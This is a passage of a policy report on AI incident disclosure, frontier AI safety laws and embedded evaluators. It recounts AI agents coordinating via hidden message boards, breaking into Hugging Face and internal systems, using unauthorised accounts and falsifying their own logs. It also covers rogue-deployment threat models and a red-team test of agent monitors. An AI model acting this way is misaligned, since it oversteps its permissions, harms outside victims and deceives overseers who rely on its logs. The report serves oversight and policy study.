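Ten incidents in a year might be alarming at a company that runs a few hundred agents and reassuring at one that runs millions. To tell the difference, a panel needs an exposure figure, which measures how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong. One possible unit is the agent-hour, meaning one agent running for one hour. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of agent-hours, as in this invented example:

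| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 12 | 4 |
| Agent-hours | 6 million | 0.5 million |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 8 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.0 to 3.5 | 2.2 to 20.5 |

Company A had three times as many incidents as Company B but a quarter of the rate. The intervals are wide because the counts are small, and they are calculated by treating incidents as independent. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after finding the same message board, so a panel would also need a rule for whether to count that as one incident or 700.

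The example also assumes that both companies notice the same share of their incidents. If Company B notices all of them and Company A only one in five, Company A's 12 reports represent about 60 incidents, or 10 per million agent-hours, which is a higher rate than Company B's. A company that improves its monitoring can thus appear to become more dangerous. The disclosure should therefore state what share of agent-hours the company monitored, and how. Before the breach, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning had focused more on internal coding work than on research runs like these tests.

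Agent-hours also differ in risk. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of ExploitGym's tasks (198 of 898), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A company that mostly runs short, easy jobs would have a low incident rate even if its models were no safer, so companies should break down the exposure figure by type of task and length of run.

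Public catalogues have no exposure figures, and Kumar and colleagues warn that theirs cannot show how often agents fail. Aviation's voluntary reporting system has the same limitation. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, news reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left the 487 records. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the study did not independently measure how consistent the labels are.

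The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. In 81 of these, or 24%, someone suffered real harm. That share depends heavily on how events became public, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent's failure does harm. Across the full catalogue, 202 records describe attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involved harm. The other 285 describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported to a vendor, and only 5 of those involved harm. One security research site supplied so many of the 336 main records that excluding its records raises the share with harm from 24% to 31%.

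The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. In the main analysis, the share of records with harm rises from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, but 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems came from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types. From least to most autonomous, the results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. Some of the groups behind these figures contain only one or two records, so autonomy may still matter, but the catalogue cannot show how much.

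The researchers work for Anaconda, a software company, and declare that it sells security products for AI agents. Such a company benefits when agents look dangerous, and this conflict of interest could affect which events the researchers collected and how they labelled them. Their main conclusion, that readers should not treat the counts as a measure of risk, works against that interest, but the choice of records deserves an independent check.

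### Who disclosed the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while following up an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and seen the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

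The first disclosure omitted the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and called the main model a "pre-release" model. A week later OpenAI added the four accounts on other services and described the model as an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. Hugging Face published a technical report on 29 July. OpenAI staff revealed the May message boards at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and three weeks later OpenAI published its 37-page report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the warnings OpenAI had missed. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that Hugging Face's report was shorter than OpenAI's but included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost entirely prose.

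OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at its offices over three visits, interviewed about nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

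The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then used a simple search, similar to one METR had outlined, to supply a much broader set. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, containing a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. The investigators learned only at this stage that agents had falsified parts of their own logs, in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the examples they found were small and easy to spot, but an investigator who relies on an agent's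 logs has to consider that the agent may have altered them.

The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's infrastructure directly. They saw only one transcript from before 7 July and none from the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, the planned fixes and how training had produced the behaviour. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not check it.

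The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have misled the investigators without their noticing. A panel that uses AI to read logs should state which model it used and how much of the work people checked.

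The investigation began on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies and evaluators should agree on access in advance, which would speed up the next inquiry.

### Counting the messages

Published counts of the agents' messages range from 70,000 to over a million, mostly because they count different things. METR received about 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most were fragments of files, because agents had split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of entries. After reassembling the files, METR had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. A few thousand more items that it could not confidently classify bring the total to "over 70,000 messages and files", which Forlini shortened to 70,000 messages.

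In its account of OpenAI's Black Hat talk, the research firm Forrester reported "hundreds of thousands of messages". That figure may count entries, or may include the boards that agents had used since May. METR's count starts on 8 July because OpenAI had wiped the earlier board two days before. METR's count is the best for comparison with another incident because it has a stated unit, place and period.

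### From event to disclosure

The dates in OpenAI's and METR's reports, and the date Forlini gives for the Black Hat talk, show how long each of OpenAI's events took to become public.

| Event at OpenAI in 2026 | Began | Staff noticed | OpenAI disclosed it | Days from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training leave one another messages | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August | 85 |
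| Agents take control of the package store | 26 June | 27 June (suspicious activity), 5 July (takeover) | 5 August | 40 |
| Agents use accounts on other outside services | 9 July | From 20 July | 28 July | 19 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 |
| Agents take over more of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July | 5 August | 17 |

The breach with an outside victim became public fastest, and the two earliest events, which happened mainly inside OpenAI, took longest. This is what one would expect if outside victims pressure companies to disclose, but five linked events at one company are weak evidence of a general pattern. The lags also depend on the starting date used. Fortune (2026) dated the agents' entry into Hugging Face's servers to 9 July, which would make that lag 12 days.

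Companies other than OpenAI have also had such events. Charnock and colleagues also cite Anthropic when they describe agents escaping from test environments, and METR notes reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. A panel could compare companies' lags only if every company recorded the same dates.

A panel would also need to know what prompted each disclosure. A disclosure is fully voluntary when the company reports something no outsider has found. When a company only confirms a press report, nobody can tell whether it would otherwise have disclosed the incident. OpenAI volunteered the events of May, although it was already under scrutiny for the breach by then. Its admission of 21 July is harder to classify. OpenAI published within a day of finding the evidence, but Hugging Face had already announced the breach and held a clue that pointed to OpenAI. If victims or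 reporters were the first to reveal most of a company's recorded incidents, a panel would have good reason to suspect there were others that nobody outside the company had noticed.

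## What companies already disclose, by law and by choice

By January 2027, the EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois will require frontier AI companies to report on the safety of their models. Companies also publish system cards and safety frameworks, which are written policies for managing catastrophic risks, and some answer a questionnaire that grew out of a G7 agreement. Nearly all of this information goes to a government office or onto a public website. Only the EU has a scientific panel that can ask for more, and the European Commission decides whether to act on the panel's request.

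### Four laws compared

California acted first among the states, passing *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act later that year and replaced the text in 2026 through *S. 8828*. Illinois followed with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). In Europe, the AI Act (2024) sets the duties, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) specifies them in more detail for companies that sign it.

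| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who must disclose | Makers of general-purpose models, with the main safety duties above 10²⁵ training calculations | Makers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
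| Who receives it | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | The state Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | Framework, report on each new model, yearly incident totals | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
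| Who checks | The AI Office, and outside evaluators whom the company chooses | Nobody routinely, but the Attorney General can sue | As in California | An auditor whom the company hires each year |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The fines differ more than anything else in the table. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company it can fine, and a smaller share for larger ones.

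### The European Union

The AI Act requires makers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must also keep technical documentation, including their evaluation methods and results, and hand it over when the Office asks.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

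Under that chapter, a company gives the AI Office a report on each new model by its release, or an interim version followed by the full report within 15 business days. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and describes the tests behind that judgement. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for many more. None of the state laws gives a regulator raw test material like this. With 50 transcripts from an intrusion test, the Office could see how often the model failed because it ran out of time rather than because it lacked the skill. But the chapter does not require companies to list every run their staff started, so the Office can sample only the evaluations it knows about.

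The chapter also calls for independent outsiders to evaluate each model. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if a proper search, such as an open call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified.

A company must file its first incident report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Of everything in the four laws, the five-day category comes closest to covering an event like the breach of Hugging Face. Reports must describe the chain of events, the root cause and any related pattern the company has noticed, which can include data on near misses.

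### California and New York

Under SB 53, anyone who releases a frontier model must publish a short report with it, covering details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with revenue over $500 million, must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

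Because the law requires only summaries, the company has wide discretion over what to disclose. The maker of the invented model Larch 3 could probably comply by publishing the same short passage about its network-intrusion test. It would break the law only if leaving out the run of 17 March, when the model scored above the company's own threshold, made the passage materially misleading. Even then, the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue, and would first have to find out that the run took place.

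When a company blacks out part of a published document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the original for five years. This rule covers what a company removes from the documents it publishes, but not tests that the documents never mention.

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York has the same rule, except that the state must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. The summaries are confidential in both states.

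California's incident reports require much less detail than Europe's. The state's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Companies may add which safeguards were on, what caused the event or how many agents were running, but the law does not require these details.

New York and Illinois both copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. None of the three laws requires a report of an event outside that definition, as the breach of Hugging Face probably was. The law firm Wiley stresses in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, but the shorter deadline applies to the same few events.

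Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, so the public will not see them. Each state will instead publish anonymized totals once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Few companies are large enough to have many incidents to report, so researchers may learn little from a total beyond whether anything happened.

No independent body regularly checks what companies file in either state. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, that date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

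Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, authorizes the new office to write rules. Under S. 8828, these can include further reporting or publication requirements, so the office could ask for fuller incident reports without a new statute. Companies cover the office's costs, which makes it less dependent on the state budget than most regulators.

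### The Illinois audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in the summer of 2026 (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. The duty to publish a safety framework also starts then, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

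Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with access to people who understand frontier AI safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published, but it can require the auditor to read the files on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking.

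These terms give the auditor better access than most outsiders get, but the audit covers only whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and model reports and whether its internal controls work. It does not assess whether the model is dangerous. If a company's framework calls for one weak test and the company runs that test, the auditor should find that it complied. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section of the law, so the auditor would examine incidents mainly by checking whether the company followed its own written procedures.

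The company can also redact the auditor's report before anyone else sees it. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the state receives the redacted copy too. The company may still redact the report if state officials ask for access to it. A regulator may therefore know less about the audit than the auditor does, although the report must describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

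Illinois requires companies to provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify their claims. This may help scientists, because it would make companies much easier to compare if the summaries contain numbers.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress could still override the three state laws, but had not done so by early December 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The act would bar states from creating new duties for developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These duties are the main subjects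 of the three state laws.

In November, Trahan outlined a revised version that would set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in force. This would be much better for disclosure, because Illinois could probably keep its audits even if Congress required none. It would also create a new dispute over which laws count as stronger. For example, a state might set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but define them more narrowly.

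The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some of them. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to override state law.

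Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they would do about AI. The disagreement over a single national standard also continues. At a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, argued for rules that companies could follow in all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to stopping states from acting for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

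### What companies disclose by choice

Companies first published system cards and safety frameworks voluntarily, and most of the contents are still voluntary. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, but the developers decide what to promise on each. They also decide how much to include in a system card beyond the required summaries.

California, New York and Illinois can all fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The threat of a fine makes clear promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause training if a model scores 50% on a named test. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation in California.

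The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is the main international scheme for voluntary disclosure by AI companies. The G7 countries began the process in 2023, and the OECD launched the framework's questionnaire in February 2025. Its 39 questions, in seven sections, cover subjects such as testing, security, governance and labels for AI-generated content. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI in an eligible country can answer, and the OECD publishes the answers, but there is no penalty for not answering.

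*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 submissions received by late November 2025 and draws on a survey of 110 people and interviews with others who had designed or used the scheme. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages because the questionnaire sets no length or format. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one wrote mainly about specific models. Some wrote as AI developers and others as AI users.

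Bogen and colleagues found that answering the questions helped some companies examine their own practices. They also argue that the open format attracted a wide range of participants, including three firms with fewer than ten staff as well as large multinationals. The answers are of little use to a scientist comparing frontier models. They can show that a company has a process for recording incidents, but the questions do not cover the records themselves. Bogen and colleagues recommend clarifying whom the reports are for and doing more to verify them.

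The United States also has voluntary arrangements. Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call in June 2026 that President Trump had just signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a legally unenforceable accord with the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

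### How complete the public record is

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best-known measure of how much companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each kind of information a company had made public. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies published least about their training data, the computing used in training, and how people use their models.

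The scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed some of the indicators and added companies they had not scored before, such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index also measures transparency in general, so a company can earn many points for describing its data and energy use while publishing little about dangerous capabilities. Still, IBM's score is evidence that a company can answer nearly all of the questions, though IBM has less to protect than frontier companies.

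In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the promises that 12 companies made in their safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a reason and a quotation from the framework for every score, so readers can check it. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

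A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median, which weakens the excuse that better commitments are impractical. Its score would be highest for governance, at 75%, and lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%. A scientific panel would most want to examine evaluation, where even the best commitments fall well short of the standard.

That standard is open to challenge. It comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who was also one of the graders, and it rewards practices from industries that had decades to develop them. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also graded only whether a commitment was present, not its quality or whether the company kept it. A company could therefore get a low score because it never wrote down its excellent practices, or score well on commitments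 it ignored.

Some findings matter however strict the standard is. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or relaxed its rules. SB 53 now partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

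Neither the index nor these grades can detect a test that a company ran and never mentioned.

### Who receives the evidence

The table shows who receives each kind of information under the four laws and the voluntary schemes. The last column lists what independent scientists get beyond the public record.

| Information | Regulators | The public | Independent scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | EU: descriptions and random samples of test material, with more on request. US states: little beyond what companies publish. | Whatever a company puts in its system card | Nothing automatically. The EU's scientific panel can ask the Commission to demand it. |
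| Capability assessments | EU: the company's full reasoning for releasing a model. US states: confidential summaries about internal use. | Summaries and results for new models from large developers | As above |
| Incidents | EU: detailed reports. US states: short reports on a few kinds of severe event. | Anonymized yearly totals in the US states, and whatever companies choose to reveal | As above |

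Scientists can read every system card and framework, and these documents contain far more than any law requires. But scientists have almost no right to see the evidence behind them.

The EU's scientific panel is the one real exception. Under the AI Act, the Commission appoints up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. If the panel needs information from a company for this work, it can send the Commission a reasoned request, and the Commission may then demand the information. The company can be fined for refusing or for giving misleading answers. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the panel can formally alert the AI Office when it suspects a model poses a serious risk.

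This is much more than the UN Panel has, but the scientific panel can still only make a request, which the Commission can refuse. The scientific panel also has to know what to ask for, and the Act does not require companies to send it a list of all their tests. Its experts must keep what they learn confidential, so other scientists would not necessarily benefit.

In the United States, scientists depend on what officials decide to publish. California's agencies may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. Neither law provides for sending them to independent scientists, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

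SB 53's whistleblower rules protect safety staff who take evidence of a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act on it, but not those who take it to a university laboratory or a scientific panel.

New York could change this fastest, because its office could add a completeness rule for safety tests to what companies must publish. Companies could still refuse to give scientists the results they withheld.

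## What outside evaluators have been shown so far

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models without going inside the companies that made them. A few now work in the companies' offices on company laptops. The difference matters to a panel because an evaluator's access limits how good its report can be.

### From a test account to a desk in the office

The invented model Larch 3 scored 31% on network intrusion. An evaluator with a test account could check that score by writing similar tasks, but a low score might only mean that the model refused tasks.

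Special versions of a model help to settle this. Charnock and colleagues note that METR and SecureBio have tested versions without the usual refusals. With such a version, an evaluator could discover that Larch 3 solves 56% of the tasks once it stops refusing. Checkpoints from the middle of training can show where a behaviour came from, because they reveal changes that can't be seen by testing only the released model. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%.

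Government institutes also test models this way, by agreement with the companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning. Many safety checks depend on reading a model's written reasoning.

Testing a model does not show how a company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise inside a company long before it releases a model, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, was seeking to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion.

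To learn about procedures, an evaluator needs written answers and internal documents. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. An evaluator with this access could ask Larch 3's maker how many times staff ran the intrusion test, but the company would still write the answer. METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and did not think the process would work if a company tried to game it.

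An evaluator with employee-like access could search the log of test runs and find the run of 17 March, in which Larch 3 scored above the company's own threshold. The evaluator could then ask the engineer who started that run why it is missing from the system card. The evaluator could also test the company's safeguards while they are running.

### The same questions for four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, is the closest anyone has come to structured disclosure across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire METR designed about what their models could do, how they used AI internally and how they monitored it.

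The companies also gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to the *Progress Report* (2026), which METR wrote for its supporters, the companies privately reported incidents to METR, described their monitoring, gave details of how their models work, and stated that they had not deliberately trained the models to make their reasoning look readable.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

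Earlier reviews had mostly examined a single model at its release. METR examined how companies were using models not yet available to the public, and Charnock and colleagues say the questionnaire produced information missing from public documents. For example, METR found that companies differ in how thoroughly they track internal computing use. This matters for the main conclusion because rogue agents need computers to run on.

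METR could check the answers about capabilities by testing the models. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also compared the companies' private incident reports with public ones and with cheating in its own tests. Answers about company practices were harder to check, because METR could hardly verify what the companies had or had not trained their models to do without seeing the training itself.

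| Part of structured disclosure | How the Frontier Risk Report compares |
|---|---|
| Recipient | METR, which could ask questions and test the models |
| Fields | One questionnaire for four companies |
| Schedule | Nothing binding, though METR thinks such assessments could be periodic |
| Completeness rule | Weak, because the report omits some supporting context without marking each omission |
| Means of checking | Fairly good for models, but weak for company practices except at Anthropic |
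| Publication | METR did not need the companies' approval |

The lack of a schedule soon mattered. The report covers February and March, but on 12 May, a week before METR published it, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving one another the messages that preceded the Hugging Face breach.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic was the exception because it had let a METR researcher work in its offices for three weeks in March. The researcher tested part of the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier company's internal systems.

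Playing the part of a misbehaving agent, the researcher found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about and so could not have reported in a questionnaire. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR judged that they would find it very hard to evade the monitors in the same way.

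One person examined part of one company's monitoring, and METR's account does not mention testing how staff respond to alerts. Such responses mattered at OpenAI in June, when staff let a test continue despite an alert.

### What followed the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting evaluators with "ongoing access". He promised them desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too.

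Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group.

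In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for Anthropic's evaluators, with only METR at the top. Evaluators in the middle get less information but, like METR, can publish freely. Those at the bottom, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers told that an "independent evaluator" reviewed a model therefore need to know which level applied.

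OpenAI followed on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo's terms are the best documented. They appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and the statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

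| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Time | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls |
| Systems | Tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Code, data, training results and checkpoints that bear on the agreed questions |
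| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR | Employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | METR publishes without approval, and Anthropic can redact a few kinds of information | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence for them |

The other three assignments at OpenAI are also specific. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run and plans to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

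Some researchers said that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but also concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

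The critics are right on the published terms, because Apollo needs approval to talk to most OpenAI staff, while an employee does not. The work could still be valuable, since METR will see checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest training run of this kind. But none of the four assignments is a full review of OpenAI's incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI around the same time, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

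### A design for continuous assessment

Charnock and colleagues, in a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, set out what embedded assessments should include. Evaluators would examine at least three areas:

- whether monitoring covers the AI agents that matter, catches harmful behaviour, and gets alerts to someone who acts on them;
- whether security controls and permissions would contain an agent if monitoring failed;
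- whether models behave as intended throughout training and use, and whether the methods that keep them doing so will work on more capable models.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Each plant has at least two. Companies change their models, tools and monitoring so often that a three-week review soon goes out of date. A company that chooses when to invite evaluators may also pick times when it expects good results.

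Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter that includes their evidence and states the limits of their access. The company would give them any information they asked for unless it had a specific reason for refusing, which it would have to tell them. It would name a senior employee to answer for its response, state publicly which recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress. Evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to the board and, as the system matures, to a government body.

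METR's arrangement at Anthropic is fairly close to this design, while Apollo's four months at OpenAI more closely resemble what Charnock and colleagues consider an interim step.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues outside the company review the evaluators' findings. That requires more people, and few organisations can do this work.

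The three areas also concern AI that companies use internally. A panel could not learn from them whether a released model could help a member of the public make a weapon. To find out, it would still need full reports of the tests described in the STREAM standard, and evaluators can often run such tests without visiting the company.

### Why companies limit access

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

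Security is a stronger argument against publication than against embedded assessment. Evaluators who work on company machines in a company office do not need to send sensitive material over the internet. Intellectual property is harder to protect, because evaluators will remember anything they overhear. Charnock and colleagues recommend a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They point out that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some ways pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

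Whether to share internal messages with evaluators is harder to decide than the critics suggest. A Slack channel can mix safety discussions with personal information and business strategy. Staff who know that outsiders are reading may also move their most candid conversations elsewhere. But without these messages, evaluators have to know whom to ask and what to ask about.

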